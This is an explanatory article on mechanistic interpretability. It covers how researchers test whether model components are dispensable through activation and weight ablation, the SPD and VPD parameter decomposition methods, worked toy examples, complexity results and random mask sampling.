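# Testing whether model components are dispensable: random and adversarial ablation sampling

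## Components, ablation and the claim that a component is not needed

Mechanistic interpretability research tries to work out how a trained neural network computes its outputs. Often, a researcher divides the network into components, picks an input, and reports that only a few of the components matter on that input and the rest can be removed. *Paper Summary*, a lay introduction from the interpretability company Goodfire, gives the example of a language model whose weights might encode both that Paris is the capital of France and that the sky is blue. On a prompt that requires neither fact, removing both should not hurt the model's performance.

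People can inspect only a limited number of components, so an explanation that names 200 out of 10,000 is useful, but only if the other 9,800 contribute nothing to the output. Studying the 200 won't reveal whether that is true. Researchers can test it by removing the other components and checking whether the output changes, though the result can depend on what they count as a component and how they remove it.

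### The parts of a language model

Most current language models are transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and keeps a vector, or list of numbers, for each token position. Each layer adds to that vector, and the model uses its final value to compute a probability for every possible next token.

Each layer contains attention heads and a multilayer perceptron (MLP) block. Attention heads move information between positions. In each head, a query matrix and a key matrix together set how much each earlier position contributes, and a value matrix and an output matrix set what it contributes. The MLP block works on one position at a time. One matrix expands the vector into a longer list of neurons, a nonlinear function passes or damps each neuron, and a second matrix shrinks the result to the original size. The numbers in these matrices are the weights, or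 parameters, which stay fixed while the activations, the vectors passing through the layer, change with every input.

*How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (Li and Subramani, 2026) treats the running sum of vectors, called the residual stream, as a shared channel. Every head and MLP block takes its input from this channel and adds its output to it. Because the outputs are added together, each head or block is a natural component. The models in the study have two to four billion parameters and between 234 and 1,188 such components. If the MLP blocks are split into single neurons, the count rises to between 229,376 and 350,208. A circuit is a small subset of components that supposedly carries out one behaviour.

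### Removing activations

Ablation means removing all or part of a component and running the model without it. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust* (Miller, Chughtai and Saunders, 2024) describes the usual method, which is to overwrite activations while the model runs. Researchers can overwrite a head's output for everything downstream, or only along a single edge, so that one later component receives the altered value and the rest receive the original.

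Ablating a component means replacing its output with another vector, since the next matrix still needs one to multiply. The simplest replacement is zero. A second is random noise, which Miller and colleagues describe as an addition to the token vectors at the input. A third is the component's mean output over many inputs. Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, average over 20,000 samples, separately for each token position. A fourth, resampling, uses the same component's output on a different input. Zero is an arbitrary value for an activation, and both zero and noise can push the model into states that don't occur in normal use. Mean and resampled values keep the model closer to its normal states, but they delete less, because they remove only the information that varies between inputs and keep whatever the component contributes on every input in the data set.

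Oskin (2026), in *Through the Looking Glass*, measured how much the choice of replacement value matters in a model with the architecture of GPT-2 small. When he replaced the components that his method had picked out as important, the prediction changed in 81 percent of cases with zeros, 74 percent with means and 75 percent with resampled values. When he kept those components and replaced all the others, the prediction survived in 33 percent of cases with zeros, 5 percent with means and 3 percent with resampled values. His explanation for this gap is that most of what the model writes at a position pushes away from the token it ends up predicting. Zeros remove all of this opposition, so the predicted token can come out stronger than in the intact model.

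Li and Subramani replaced the values of ablated components with zeros, then repeated their experiments with means and reached the same conclusions. This fits Oskin's first result, because their main tests also removed the supposedly important components. Testing whether the remaining components are unnecessary requires removing those instead, and the result can then depend on the replacement value.

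### Removing weights

The alternative is to ablate parts of the weight matrices instead of the activations. *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey, 2025) describes a method, SPD, that splits each weight matrix into a sum of very simple matrices, called subcomponents, and ablates a subcomponent by multiplying it by a number below 1. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues, 2026) applies this scheme to a whole language model, using a method called VPD, for adVersarial Parameter Decomposition.

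A subcomponent is a rank-one matrix, the outer product of two vectors U and V. Its entry in row i and column j is the i-th number of U times the j-th number of V. Multiplying an input x by this matrix is the same as taking the dot product of V and x, which measures how strongly x points along V, and multiplying U by that number. A subcomponent therefore responds to only one direction in its input, and its output always lies along the direction of U.

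Here is a 2 by 2 matrix W, split into two subcomponents and a remainder:

```
     W               A            B            Delta
[ 2.1  1.0 ]     [ 2  1 ]     [ 0  0 ]     [ 0.1   0.0 ]
[ 4.0  4.9 ]  =  [ 4  2 ]  +  [ 0  3 ]  +  [ 0.0  -0.1 ]
```

A has U = (1, 2) and V = (2, 1). B has U = (0, 1) and V = (0, 3). On the input (1, 0), A contributes (2, 4) and B contributes nothing, because the dot product of (0, 3) and (1, 0) is zero. Deleting or halving B would therefore not change the result on this input. On the input (1, -2), A contributes nothing and B contributes (0, -6). On (0, 1), both contribute. In a network with later layers, a subcomponent can also have a nonzero output that doesn't affect the final result, for instance because the neuron it feeds stays off either way.

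This is only one of infinitely many ways to split W into two rank-one matrices. SPD and VPD find a split by gradient descent, using training losses that favour splits in which few subcomponents matter on any one input. They can also use more subcomponents than the matrix has rows or columns. This allows for superposition, in which a network uses more features or circuits than it has neurons, with small interference between them.

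The last matrix in the example, which VPD calls the Delta-component, is the original matrix minus the sum of its subcomponents. Including it makes the pieces add up exactly to the trained weights. VPD defines it as dispensable on every input. But a remainder can have any rank and could in principle account for a good deal of computation, so Bushnaq and colleagues ablate it in their tests along with everything else and add a penalty on its size. In their finished decomposition, the mean squared entry of the remainders is 0.0000024. Removing the remainders while keeping every subcomponent intact raises the model's cross-entropy loss (the average negative log probability it assigns to the correct next token) from 2.71 to 2.72.

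They also argue that ablating weights avoids the need to choose a replacement activation. This is true, but not entirely. Setting B to zero also sets its contribution to the output to zero, which amounts to zero ablation of a small part of the activation. If a subcomponent supplied the same constant on every input, mean ablation would leave that constant in place, while ablating the weights would remove it. If the model relies on the constant, the subcomponent would then count as important on every input. The advantage of ablating weights is that zero has a clear meaning, because the subcomponents sum to the weight matrix and removing one subtracts it from that sum.

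*Artificial Aphasias in Lesioned Language Models* (2026) partly tests whether zero is an unusual value for weights. The experiment overwrote the same weights in the one-billion-parameter model Gemma-3-1B-IT, once with zero and once with the overall mean weight. The damage to the output differed by a median of 0.008 on a base-10 logarithmic scale, or about 2 percent. A small difference was to be expected because the replacement values were tiny compared with the weights they replaced. The test used only 20 prompts and changed single matrix entries, so it gives the subcomponent method only some support.

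### Causal importance, source and mask

A component is dispensable on an input if ablating it, to any degree and in any combination with other dispensable components, does not materially change the output. The papers call such a component "causally unimportant". SPD and VPD assign each subcomponent a separate causal importance g, between 0 and 1, for every input (in a language model, for every token position). A g of 0 means the subcomponent is dispensable on that input, 1 means it has to stay whole, and 0.5 means one can shrink it to half its size but no further.

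Measuring g directly would take far too many runs of the model, so a second network predicts it. SPD used a tiny MLP for each subcomponent, whose only input was the dot product of V and the incoming activation. VPD uses a single eight-layer transformer for all subcomponents. It takes in the activations that enter every decomposed matrix and has access to the whole text, including tokens after the current position. Based on the dimensions in the paper, it has roughly 540 million weights, about eight times as many as the model it helps explain.

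During training, the ablated model has to reproduce the original output, which raises g for the subcomponents that output depends on. A penalty on g lowers it for the rest. Without the penalty, the predictor could output 1 for every subcomponent and still meet the first requirement. Even after training, g is a prediction and can be wrong. The more serious error is a g that is too low, because the explanation then leaves out something the model uses.

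Testing the forecast means running the model with the supposedly dispensable subcomponents at various strengths. Each subcomponent gets a source r between 0 and 1, and the source sets the mask m, the number that actually multiplies the subcomponent:

m = g + (1 - g)r

| Causal importance g | m when r = 0 | m when r = 0.4 | m when r = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.4 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.7 | 1 |
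| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

g sets a floor for the mask, and r picks a point between that floor and 1. When g = 0, the mask equals r and can take any value from 0 to 1. When g = 1, r has no effect. Setting every r to 1 recovers the original model, whatever the values of g.

In the earlier example, B contributes (0, 3) on the input (0, 1). If the predictor outputs 0.5 and the source is 0.4, the mask is 0.7 and B contributes (0, 2.1). With A and the remainder left whole, the matrix returns (1, 4.0) instead of (1, 4.9). If the rest of the network turns both into the same final output, this trial is consistent with the prediction. In a real run, every subcomponent has its own mask at every token position, so the model in effect uses slightly different matrices from one token to the next. The remainders are masked too, with g fixed at 0. SPD draws the sources at random, and VPD also searches for the most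 damaging ones.

### How far apart two outputs are

"The same output" needs a measure. The papers call the distance between the masked model's output and the target model's output the reconstruction loss (the target model being the trained network under study). For language models they use the Kullback-Leibler divergence, or KL divergence. Write P(t) for the probability that the target model gives to next token t, and Q(t) for the masked model's probability. Then

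KL = sum over all tokens t of P(t) × ln( P(t) / Q(t) )

Suppose there are only two tokens, "her" and "his", and the target model gives them probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1. If the masked model gives 0.6 and 0.4, the divergence is 0.9 × ln(1.5) + 0.1 × ln(0.25) = 0.365 - 0.139, or about 0.23. The masked model still gives "her" the higher probability, but by a much smaller margin. If it swaps the target's two probabilities, the divergence is 1.76. If it matches the target exactly, the divergence is 0.

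Bushnaq and colleagues report values from 0.24 to 40.2 for one and the same decomposition, depending on how they choose the masks. To get a feel for that range, imagine a target model that is certain of the next token. A divergence of 0.24 then means that the masked model gives this token a probability of 79 percent. At 40 the probability is about 4 in a billion billion. Plain ignorance would do much better than that. Their model has a vocabulary of 50,277 tokens, and a masked model that spread its probability evenly over all of them would have a divergence of at most 10.8, the natural logarithm of 50,277. A value of 40 takes a model that is confidently wrong. (The reported figures are averages over many inputs, so a moderate value can also hide a few disasters among many near-perfect matches.)

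### The 67-million-parameter model

The target model for VPD is a four-layer transformer with 67 million parameters, which Bushnaq and colleagues trained on part of the Pile, a large public collection of text. It is very small by the standards of 2026. Each layer has six attention heads and six weight matrices to decompose: query, key, value, output, and the two in the MLP block. These 24 matrices contain about 28 million parameters. The other 39 million or so are in the table that converts tokens to vectors and back, which VPD does not decompose.

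Training began with 38,912 subcomponents across the 24 matrices, and the number per matrix varied by type. The first MLP matrix in each layer (768 by 3,072) had 3,072 subcomponents, four times its maximum rank, while the query matrix (768 by 768) had 512. By the end of training, 9,972 subcomponents were still alive, meaning that each had an average causal importance above one millionth.

| Layer | Subcomponents at the start | Alive at the end | Average number with g above 0 per token position |
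|---|---|---|---|
| First | 9,728 | 3,709 | 44.6 |
| Second | 9,728 | 848 | 18.9 |
| Third | 9,728 | 1,943 | 49.5 |
| Fourth | 9,728 | 3,472 | 92.0 |
| All | 38,912 | 9,972 | 205.0 |

At an average token position, 205 subcomponents have a causal importance above zero. That is an average of eight or nine rank-one pieces for each of the 24 matrices, where the full matrix may have a rank as high as 768. The prediction is that the remaining 9,767 living subcomponents, 98 percent of the total, can be ablated in any way without changing the model's output.

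## Why the claim must hold for every combination, and why not all can be tried

Suppose the causal importance predictor marks 9,767 subcomponents as dispensable at one token position. A researcher could remove them one at a time and check the output each time, which takes 9,767 runs of the model, or remove them all at once, which takes one run. Even if the output stays the same in both checks, it might still change when she removes a particular set of 4,000, or shrinks them all to half their size.

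The definition of "dispensable" covers those cases as well. In the SPD paper, Bushnaq and colleagues write it as a condition on the sources:

f(x | W masked with m = g + (1 - g)r) ≈ f(x | W), for every choice of r between 0 and 1

Here f(x | W) is the output on input x with weights W, and every subcomponent has its own g, r and m. In the VPD paper's shorter version, every set of components that contains the important ones must be enough to reproduce the output. Bushnaq and colleagues call this property mechanistic faithfulness.

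A claim that some components aren't needed can mean that each can be ablated alone, that all can be ablated together, or that any combination can be ablated, to any degree. The third claim implies the other two. Either of the first two can be true without the other, and both can be true while the model still fails on some combination in between.

### Cancellation, backups and half-removed components

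Two toy models show how the tests come apart. Each has two components, A and B, with masks a and b.

| Output | Intact | A removed | B removed | Both removed | Both halved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 + a - b | 5 | 4 | 6 | 5 | 5 |
| min(1, a + b) | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

In the model 5 + a - b, components A and B contribute +1 and -1, which cancel. Removing A alone lowers the output from 5 to 4, because A no longer offsets B. A researcher who only removes both together will see no change and conclude that neither does anything. The any-combination condition counts both as important.

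*Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (Hadad, Katz and Bassan, 2026) gives a slightly larger case. Its toy network has two binary inputs, x1 and x2, and six components whose outputs are combined with XOR, an operation that returns 1 when an odd number of its inputs are 1. One component outputs x2, two output x1, two output the XOR of x1 and x2, and one always outputs 0. The duplicates cancel, so the network outputs x2. The component that outputs x2 can do this on its own, so the other five pass the all-together test. But removing only one of the duplicates leaves its twin uncancelled, which makes the output wrong. Under the any-combination condition, only the component that always outputs 0 is dispensable.

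The strict condition therefore expands the explanation from one component to five. Someone who wants the smallest circuit with the same behaviour should prefer the single component, but an explanation of what this particular network computes should include the duplicates, because the network computes x1 twice and goes wrong if either copy is missing.

Cancellation also makes the common procedure of deleting components one at a time, as long as the output stays the same, fail. Suppose three components remain, the one that outputs x2 and the two copies of x1. Deleting any one of them changes the output, so the procedure stops, although deleting both copies together would not change it.

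The model min(1, a + b) has the opposite problem. Either component alone brings the output to 1, so each is a backup for the other, as some attention heads in GPT-2 small are. Removing only A or only B leaves the output at 1, so both components look dispensable in the one-at-a-time test, but removing both drops the output to 0.

Backups also mean that the strict condition can have several right answers. A can have a causal importance of 1 and B a causal importance of 0, since a then stays at 1 whatever happens to b. The reverse also works, as does giving both 0.5, because two masks of at least 0.5 always add up to at least 1. The condition only rules out causal importances that add up to less than 1. In SPD and VPD, the choice between these answers depends on the penalty on g, which adds up g^p over all subcomponents for some positive power p. With p = 0.5, the penalty is 1 for keeping one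 component whole and about 1.41 for splitting the importance evenly. With p = 2, the even split has the lower penalty, at 0.5. A causal importance of 0 therefore depends on which other subcomponents the explanation keeps.

Partial removal can fail where full removal succeeds. Take a single component with mask m that feeds two neurons, and let the output be

ReLU(2m - 1) + ReLU(1 - 2m)

ReLU is a common neuron function that returns its input if the input is positive and 0 otherwise. When the component is intact (m = 1), the first neuron gives 1 and the second gives 0. When the component is removed (m = 0), the first gives 0 and the second gives 1. The output is 1 in both cases. At m = 0.5, both neurons give 0, and so does the output. If the largest acceptable change is 0.1, every mask value between 0.05 and 0.95 fails, and a researcher who tries only complete removal will miss these failures.

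The test must cover partial removals, even if nobody plans to run a model with half a component, because what counts as a whole component is partly arbitrary. One can replace any subcomponent with two identical copies of half its size, which add up to the same matrix. Removing one copy is then the same as setting the original mask to 0.5. Under a rule that covered only whole removals, the component above would pass before the split and fail after it, even though the model had not changed. Bushnaq and colleagues make a related criticism of earlier methods that learn a mask for each part of a network and then use that same mask as the ablation. Such training doesn't test what happens when the discarded parts are only partly removed, and they think the resulting subnetworks would be very unlikely to pass such a test.

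How much all this matters depends on how the components interact. If the output were a plain sum of contributions, a component that changes nothing when removed alone would change nothing in any company, and the one-at-a-time test would be enough. Even then the changes would have to be exactly zero. If 9,767 components each shift the output by a harmless 0.001, removing all of them can shift it by 9.8. (An objection to the strict condition starts from the same arithmetic, since a determined search can add up interference noise that never adds up in normal use.)

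### The lookup table

The all-together test can not only miss things but also pass an explanation that is complete nonsense, as Bushnaq and colleagues show with a decomposition that nobody would want.

Suppose a decomposition has one made-up component for every data point x, with weights that produce the target model's output on x. This component has a causal importance of 1 on x and 0 on every other input. These components won't add up to the model's weights, so the decomposition includes one more component that contains the difference and has a causal importance of 0 everywhere. On every training input, the decomposition then needs just one component, and removing all the others leaves the output exactly right. But the components are a lookup table of the training data. They can be constructed from the model's inputs and outputs without looking inside it, and they have nothing to do with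 how it works.

This can happen even in a model with two weights. If the weights are (2, 3), the output is two times the first input plus three times the second, so it is 5 on the input (1, 1) and 8 on (1, 2). We can invent a component P = (5, 0), which also gives 5 on (1, 1), and a component Q = (0, 4), which also gives 8 on (1, 2). Subtracting P and Q from the model's weights leaves R = (-3, -1).

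| Components kept | Resulting weights | Output on (1, 1) | Output on (1, 2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| P, Q and R (the model) | (2, 3) | 5 | 8 |
| P | (5, 0) | 5 | 5 |
| Q | (0, 4) | 4 | 8 |
| P and Q | (5, 4) | 9 | 13 |
| P and R | (2, -1) | 1 | 0 |
| Q and R | (-3, 3) | 0 | 3 |

The explanation "P on the first input, Q on the second" passes the all-together test perfectly but is useless on any new input. For the input (2, 1), the model outputs 7, while P gives 10 and Q gives 4.

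The strict condition excludes it. If Q and R were dispensable on (1, 1), putting either back would not change the output, but putting Q back gives 9 and putting R back gives 1. In general, a component that is unimportant on some input must not affect the output there, whatever strength it is restored to, and nothing ensures that a made-up component that fits only its own data point will meet this requirement. Bushnaq and colleagues expect the condition to also prevent a milder version of the problem, in which a decomposition splits one general mechanism into many specialised components that each memorise a few cases.

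(In this small example the one-at-a-time test would also catch the trick, because removing only Q leaves P and R, with an output of 1. The lookup table is an argument against relying on the all-together test.)

### Merging two explanations

Researchers usually want to explain how a model does something in general, such as closing brackets or picking pronouns, rather than how it handles one input. The strict condition lets them build that account by combining explanations of many inputs.

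Let S1 be the set of components that matter on input x1, and S2 the set that matters on x2. Write f(x | S) for the output on x when the model keeps only the components in S. If the strict condition holds, then

f(x1 | S1) ≈ f(x1 | S1 ∪ S2)

f(x2 | S2) ≈ f(x2 | S1 ∪ S2)

where S1 ∪ S2 is the union, all the components in either set. The proof takes one step. On x1, everything outside S1 is dispensable in any combination, so one is free to remove everything except the members of S2. What remains is the union. The same reasoning works for x2. A single smaller model therefore accounts for both inputs, and one can add a third input, and a fourth, in the same way. At an average of 205 subcomponents per token position in VPD, the union for two positions has at most 410, and fewer if the sets overlap.

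The lookup table fails here as well. Merging P and Q gives a model that outputs 9 and 13 where the target outputs 5 and 8. Merging does work for the genuine decomposition of the same model, A = (2, 0) and B = (0, 3). Only A matters on the input (1, 0), where the output is 2, and only B matters on (0, 1), where the output is 3. Keeping both still gives 2 and 3, because each contributes nothing on the other's input.

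This is a good argument, but it supports a weaker condition than the full one. Merging explanations requires being able to put back whole sets of components that matter on other inputs, not arbitrary selections of components, each at an arbitrary strength. Bushnaq and colleagues say they don't know how much robustness merging needs, or whether their decomposition has enough of it.

### Separate masks for parts that belong together

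Another complaint is that VPD gives every subcomponent its own mask. It waits until after training to group subcomponents that tend to matter at the same time into larger components.

In the earlier model, 5 + a - b, if A and B are two parts of one mechanism, they should share a mask m. The output is then 5 + m - m, which is 5 for any m, so the merged component can be ablated by any amount without changing the output. With separate masks, the test can remove A and leave B, which changes the output, so both count as important. Two separate masks give a square of possible settings, while a shared mask gives only its diagonal. The difference grows quickly with the number of subcomponents. Ten subcomponents with separate masks can be on or off in 1,024 ways, but a component made from all ten can be on or off in only two.

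Bushnaq and colleagues accept this point. Their test is stricter than it needs to be, and the likely price is that some explanations come out longer than necessary. They don't know how large the effect is in practice. Grouping the subcomponents during training would let the test use the shared masks, and they suggest this for future methods. (In their own analyses they seldom used the groups at all, because most subcomponents made sense individually.)

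However, this fix can hide a genuine failure if the training procedure may put any two subcomponents under one mask, because it can group the two that cause the failure. With a large enough group, the any-combination test becomes the all-together test with partial removal added. The groups therefore need a justification other than making the test easier to pass.

### How many combinations there are

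For 9,767 dispensable subcomponents at one token position, the number of tests grows as follows. The times assume a computer that can run the model a million times per second.

| What one removes | Number of runs | Time |
|---|---|---|
| All of them together | 1 | a millionth of a second |
| Each one alone | 9,767 | 0.01 seconds |
| Every pair | 47,692,261 | 48 seconds |
| Every group of three | about 155 billion | 1.8 days |
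| Every combination | 2^9767, or about 10^2940 | about 10^2934 seconds |

The universe is about 4 × 10^17 seconds old.

That count covers only complete removals at a single token position. Allowing one intermediate setting, so that each mask can be 0, 0.5 or 1, raises it to about 10^4660. Real masks can take any value between 0 and 1, so the number of combinations is infinite. Bushnaq and colleagues give this reason in the SPD paper for sampling combinations instead of trying them all. Each token position also has its own masks, and the VPD target model handles texts of up to 512 tokens. If every position had the average number of dispensable subcomponents, a 512-token text would have about five million masks, and the number of on-off combinations would have about a million and a half digits.

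This leaves out the 28,940 subcomponents that were no longer alive at the end of training, which VPD also predicts to be dispensable.

### Is there a shortcut?

The worst combination of ablations is hard to find because a component's effect can depend on which others are present. The number of combinations doesn't by itself make the problem hard. A list of 1,000 names has about 10^2567 orders, yet a laptop can alphabetize it in a fraction of a second. If a model's output were a sum of separate contributions, finding the worst combination would be just as easy. One would measure each contribution, then remove either all the positive ones or all the negative ones, whichever group has the larger total magnitude.

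Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham (2025), in *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability*, worked out how hard such questions are for multilayer perceptrons, networks that consist only of layers of neurons. One of their problems is very close to the claim at issue. It is to decide whether a network's output on a given input stays the same no matter which neurons one removes from a given set H, up to a limit of k neurons.

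They prove that this problem is coNP-complete. If the answer is "no", anyone given a damaging set can confirm it by removing that set and running the network once. No comparably short proof is known for a "yes". An algorithm that answered the question quickly for every network would also solve many other problems that computer scientists have failed to solve efficiently for half a century. The problem is at least as hard when the output must be preserved for all possible inputs instead of one.

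A fast, reliable test of dispensability would also solve the satisfiability problem (SAT), for which nobody knows an efficient general method. Suppose a network has n neurons that each output 1, and its later layers evaluate a logical formula with n variables, treating 1 as true and 0 as false. Removing a neuron makes its variable false. Suppose also that the formula is false when every variable is true, so the intact network outputs 0. Some combination of removals then changes the output if and only if some assignment of true and false makes the formula true. Deciding whether such an assignment exists is SAT. This construction needs no limit k on the number of removals, so it applies directly to the claim about any combination.

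Adolfi and colleagues show that the problem stays hard even when a network has few layers, few inputs and outputs, and small weights and biases. It becomes easier when H is small. With 20 candidate neurons there are about a million subsets, so one can try them all, but 9,767 candidates have far too many subsets for that.

They also consider the attacker's version of the question, which is to find a small set of neurons whose removal changes the output. That problem is NP-complete, and on standard assumptions they rule out five kinds of efficient approximation, including methods that are right only most of the time. So one shouldn't expect any procedure, gradient-based or otherwise, to find the worst set of ablations reliably in every network. More hopefully, they note that one can translate the single-input problem into SAT, and modern SAT solvers often succeed on large practical instances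 even though the worst case is hard.

These results concern the worst case, and networks built to encode logic puzzles may be much harder to analyze than networks trained on text. Adolfi and colleagues acknowledge that trained networks could have some internal structure that makes the questions easy, but they interpret the unfaithful circuits and inconsistent methods found in experiments so far as evidence against this. A method can also fail on an easy problem, so these failures alone don't settle how hard the problem is for trained networks.

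### Certifying a circuit exactly

For very small networks, a neural-network verifier can prove that a circuit survives an entire continuous range of replacements. A verifier is a program that computes guaranteed bounds on a network's output over a whole region of inputs at once.

A crude version of the idea works on the example ReLU(2m - 1) + ReLU(1 - 2m). If m is between 0 and 1, then 2m - 1 and 1 - 2m are both between -1 and 1. Each ReLU is therefore between 0 and 1, and the sum is between 0 and 2. This bound is correct but too loose, since the output never exceeds 1. Splitting the range of m at 0.5 tightens the bound to between 0 and 1 in both halves, because the first ReLU is always 0 in the lower half and the second is always 0 in the upper half. Verifiers use better bounds, but when those are still too loose, they also split the problem into cases, and the number of cases can double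 with every neuron.

Hadad and colleagues applied a leading verifier, alpha-beta-CROWN, to circuits in image networks. They run the circuit on an image and give every component outside the circuit the activation it would have on some nearby image. For their network that recognises handwritten digits (the MNIST data set), "nearby" means that no pixel differs by more than 0.01. The verifier guarantees that, whichever of the infinitely many nearby images is used, the circuit's score for the correct digit stays within 0.5 of the full network's score. To find such a circuit, they start from the whole network, try removing components one at a time, and accept a removal only if the verifier can certify what is left.

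For comparison, they also searched for circuits in the usual way, replacing removed components with zeros or their means, then used the verifier to check those circuits against the same continuous range.

| Network's task | Components | Kept in the certified circuit (average) | Time to find it | Circuits found with zeros that pass | Circuits found with means that pass |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steering a taxiing aircraft (TaxiNet) | 8 filters | 5.4 | 176 s | 57% | 63% |
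| Handwritten digits (MNIST) | 31 neurons | 17.0 | 715 s | 58% | 56% |
| Traffic signs (GTSRB) | 48 filters | 34.3 | 2,907 s | 38% | 41% |
| Small photographs (CIFAR-10) | 72 filters | 65.6 | 5,409 s | 46% | 33% |

The ordinary circuits had all passed their own test, which used one fixed replacement value per component, but between a third and two thirds of them held up once the values could vary. The searches with fixed values took 0.3 seconds or less on average. The certified search on CIFAR-10 took an hour and a half to find a circuit that leaves out only six or seven filters.

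The certificates cover only small changes to the removed components, because activations on a nearby image are close to those on the original. With a small enough radius, almost any component would count as unnecessary. On MNIST, the certified circuits contain 11.3 neurons on average at a radius of 0.005 and 23.2 at a radius of 0.05, and at the larger radius only about 1 percent of the ordinary circuits pass. A neuron that supplies the same large constant on all nearby images can count as unnecessary, even though setting it to zero might ruin the output.

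The certificate also doesn't automatically cover every combination, because all the replacement values in each check come from the same nearby image. Hadad and colleagues prove that adding components back to a certified circuit can never break it if three conditions hold. The circuit must also be certified for small changes to its own input, the range of replacement images must include those changed inputs, and any mixture of activations from different images in the range must itself be a possible set of activations. Real networks will often violate the last condition, because neurons that respond to the same pixels can't vary independently. The masks in SPD and VPD satisfy the equivalent condition because each mask can take any allowed value regardless of the others. A verifier that could handle these masks would therefore establish the any-combination claim for the input being tested.

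No current verifier comes close to the necessary scale. The MNIST network has 10,479 parameters, while VPD's target model has 67 million. Even at the scale of these four networks, the verifier returned no result within two minutes for 31 percent of the ordinary circuits on CIFAR-10. The pass rates in the table exclude those cases.

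## Random sampling of ablations

There are too many combinations of ablations to run a model under all of them, but it is easy to pick some at random and count how many change the output. Bushnaq and colleagues at first used random masks only to check finished decompositions. Stefan Heimersheim then suggested training on random masks as well, which led to SPD.

### A training step

Each training step in SPD goes as follows.

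1. Run the target model on a batch of inputs and record its outputs, along with the activations that enter each weight matrix.
2. From those activations, predict g for every subcomponent with its small MLP.
3. Draw a source r for every subcomponent on every input, independently and uniformly between 0 and 1.
4. Turn each source into a mask, m = g + (1 - g)r.
5. Multiply each subcomponent by its mask, add up the results to get new weight matrices, and run the model with those.
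6. Measure the distance D between the new output and the original one.

One can repeat the last four steps S times with new sources. The reconstruction loss on an input x is the average distance:

L = (1/S) × sum over s = 1, ..., S of D( f(x | W masked with r_s), f(x | W) )

D is the KL divergence for language models. For models that output ordinary numbers it can be the mean squared error.

SPD has no Delta-component. A separate loss penalises the squared difference between each weight matrix and the sum of its subcomponents. Gradient descent adjusts U, V and the small MLPs to lower both losses and the penalty on g.

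Suppose the model needs a subcomponent but the predicted g is 0. The subcomponent then runs at a random strength, half of its full strength on average, and the output gets worse. Raising g slightly raises the mask by (1 - r) times as much, so gradient descent can increase g. SPD's predecessor, Attribution-based Parameter Decomposition (APD), kept only the k components that a gradient-based estimate ranked highest on each input. The others received no gradient, so APD had trouble correcting a wrong ranking, and researchers had to choose k in advance.

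Goodfire's *Towards Scalable Parameter Decomposition* compares SPD to Jenga, the game in which players pull blocks out of a tower without toppling it. It would be a stranger game of Jenga than usual, since every loose block shrinks by a random amount at the same moment. (Li and Janson's uniform gradient sampling uses random partial ablations in a similar way, to find circuits in attention models.)

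Random masks do well on the toy models that defeat simpler tests. Assume that the predictor gives every component a g of 0.

| Output | Test that misses the problem | What random masks do (arithmetic) |
|---|---|---|
| 5 + a - b | Removing both together | Shift the output by 1/3 on average |
| min(1, a + b) | Removing either one alone | Change the output in half of all draws |
| ReLU(2m - 1) + ReLU(1 - 2m) | Removing the component completely | Change the output by more than 0.1 in 90% of draws |

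A handful of draws would expose all three.

### Masking all the matrices, one of them, or a few

The loss above masks every weight matrix in the model at once, which makes it noisy. SPD therefore adds a layerwise loss, which masks a single matrix, leaves the rest of the model unchanged, and measures the change in the final output. It does this for each matrix and averages the results.

Masking only one matrix is the same as setting r to 1 for every subcomponent in the others. The any-combination condition already covers that case, so the layerwise loss adds no new requirement. But uniform draws over the whole model would practically never produce it, because each draw disturbs every matrix.

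Each kind of masking can reveal failures that the other misses. Suppose the output is min(1, a + b), with A and B in different matrices. If a run masks only A's matrix, B stays intact and the output stays at 1, so the layerwise loss never reflects the model's need for one of the two. Masking both matrices reveals this need in half of all draws.

*Decomposition of Small Transformer Models* (Christensen and Smith, 2025) describes the opposite failure. If the training data consist of one sentence, such as "Tiger Woods plays golf", the decomposition can put a few subcomponents in the last layer that write "golf" directly, making nearly everything before them seem dispensable. The trained model contains no such shortcut. Since the subcomponents have to add up to the trained weights, others in the last layer must cancel the shortcut when none of that layer is masked. A run that masks only the earlier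 layers restores this cancellation, so the missing computation causes an error.

In the VPD paper, Bushnaq and colleagues report that combining the all-at-once and layerwise losses worked better than using either alone, because the combination covers more varied ablations. The drawback is that the layerwise loss takes 24 runs per sample when there are 24 matrices.

VPD replaces both losses with one that masks a random subset of the 24 matrices. For each token position, it draws a number uniformly from 1 to 24 and masks that many matrices. It masks a single matrix one time in 24, and all 24 matrices equally often. This loss needs only one run of the model and also covers subsets of intermediate size. Christensen and Smith had introduced a similar loss a few months earlier to prevent the "golf" shortcut.

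### One sample per step

Both SPD and VPD set S to 1, so each input gets one set of random masks per training step. Bushnaq and colleagues report that more samples made little difference to training, although one seems very few for a space with infinitely many points.

The likely reason is that training has many steps and each one draws new masks. A single draw gives a noisy gradient, but the noise has no consistent direction, so it largely averages out over many steps. Stochastic gradient descent relies on the same effect when it uses a small batch of data instead of the whole data set. SPD's runs on its smallest toy models had 40,000 steps of 4,096 inputs, or about 164 million sets of masks. VPD's run had 400,000 steps of 64 texts with 512 tokens each, or about 13 billion token positions, each with its own masks.

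None of this means that one draw is enough to test a finished decomposition. There, a single good result says very little.

### Toy models with known mechanisms

Bushnaq and colleagues tested SPD on small networks for which they could work out, at least in part, what the right decomposition should be.

The simplest is a toy model of superposition. It compresses five numbers, most of them usually zero, into two, and then has to reproduce the five. Its output is ReLU(WᵀWx + b), where W has two rows and five columns. Each column is the direction in which the model stores one of the inputs. When an input is zero, its column stores nothing, so the right decomposition has one subcomponent per column. SPD started with 20 subcomponents. Five of them converged on the five columns, and the other 15 shrank to almost nothing. SPD also worked on a larger version with 40 inputs and ten dimensions.

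They then inserted an identity matrix, which leaves its input unchanged, into the middle of each model. A method that only rewards sparse explanations might split this matrix into many pieces, such as one for each input feature. SPD used two subcomponents for the 2 by 2 identity matrix and ten for the 10 by 10 one, the fewest rank-one matrices that can sum to each. APD failed on these models.

| Toy model | Match in direction (1 = perfect) | Length relative to the true column |
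|---|---|---|
| 5 inputs, 2 dimensions | 1.000 | 0.993 |
| 40 inputs, 10 dimensions | 1.000 | 1.010 |
| 5 inputs, 2 dimensions, identity matrix | 1.000 | 0.992 |
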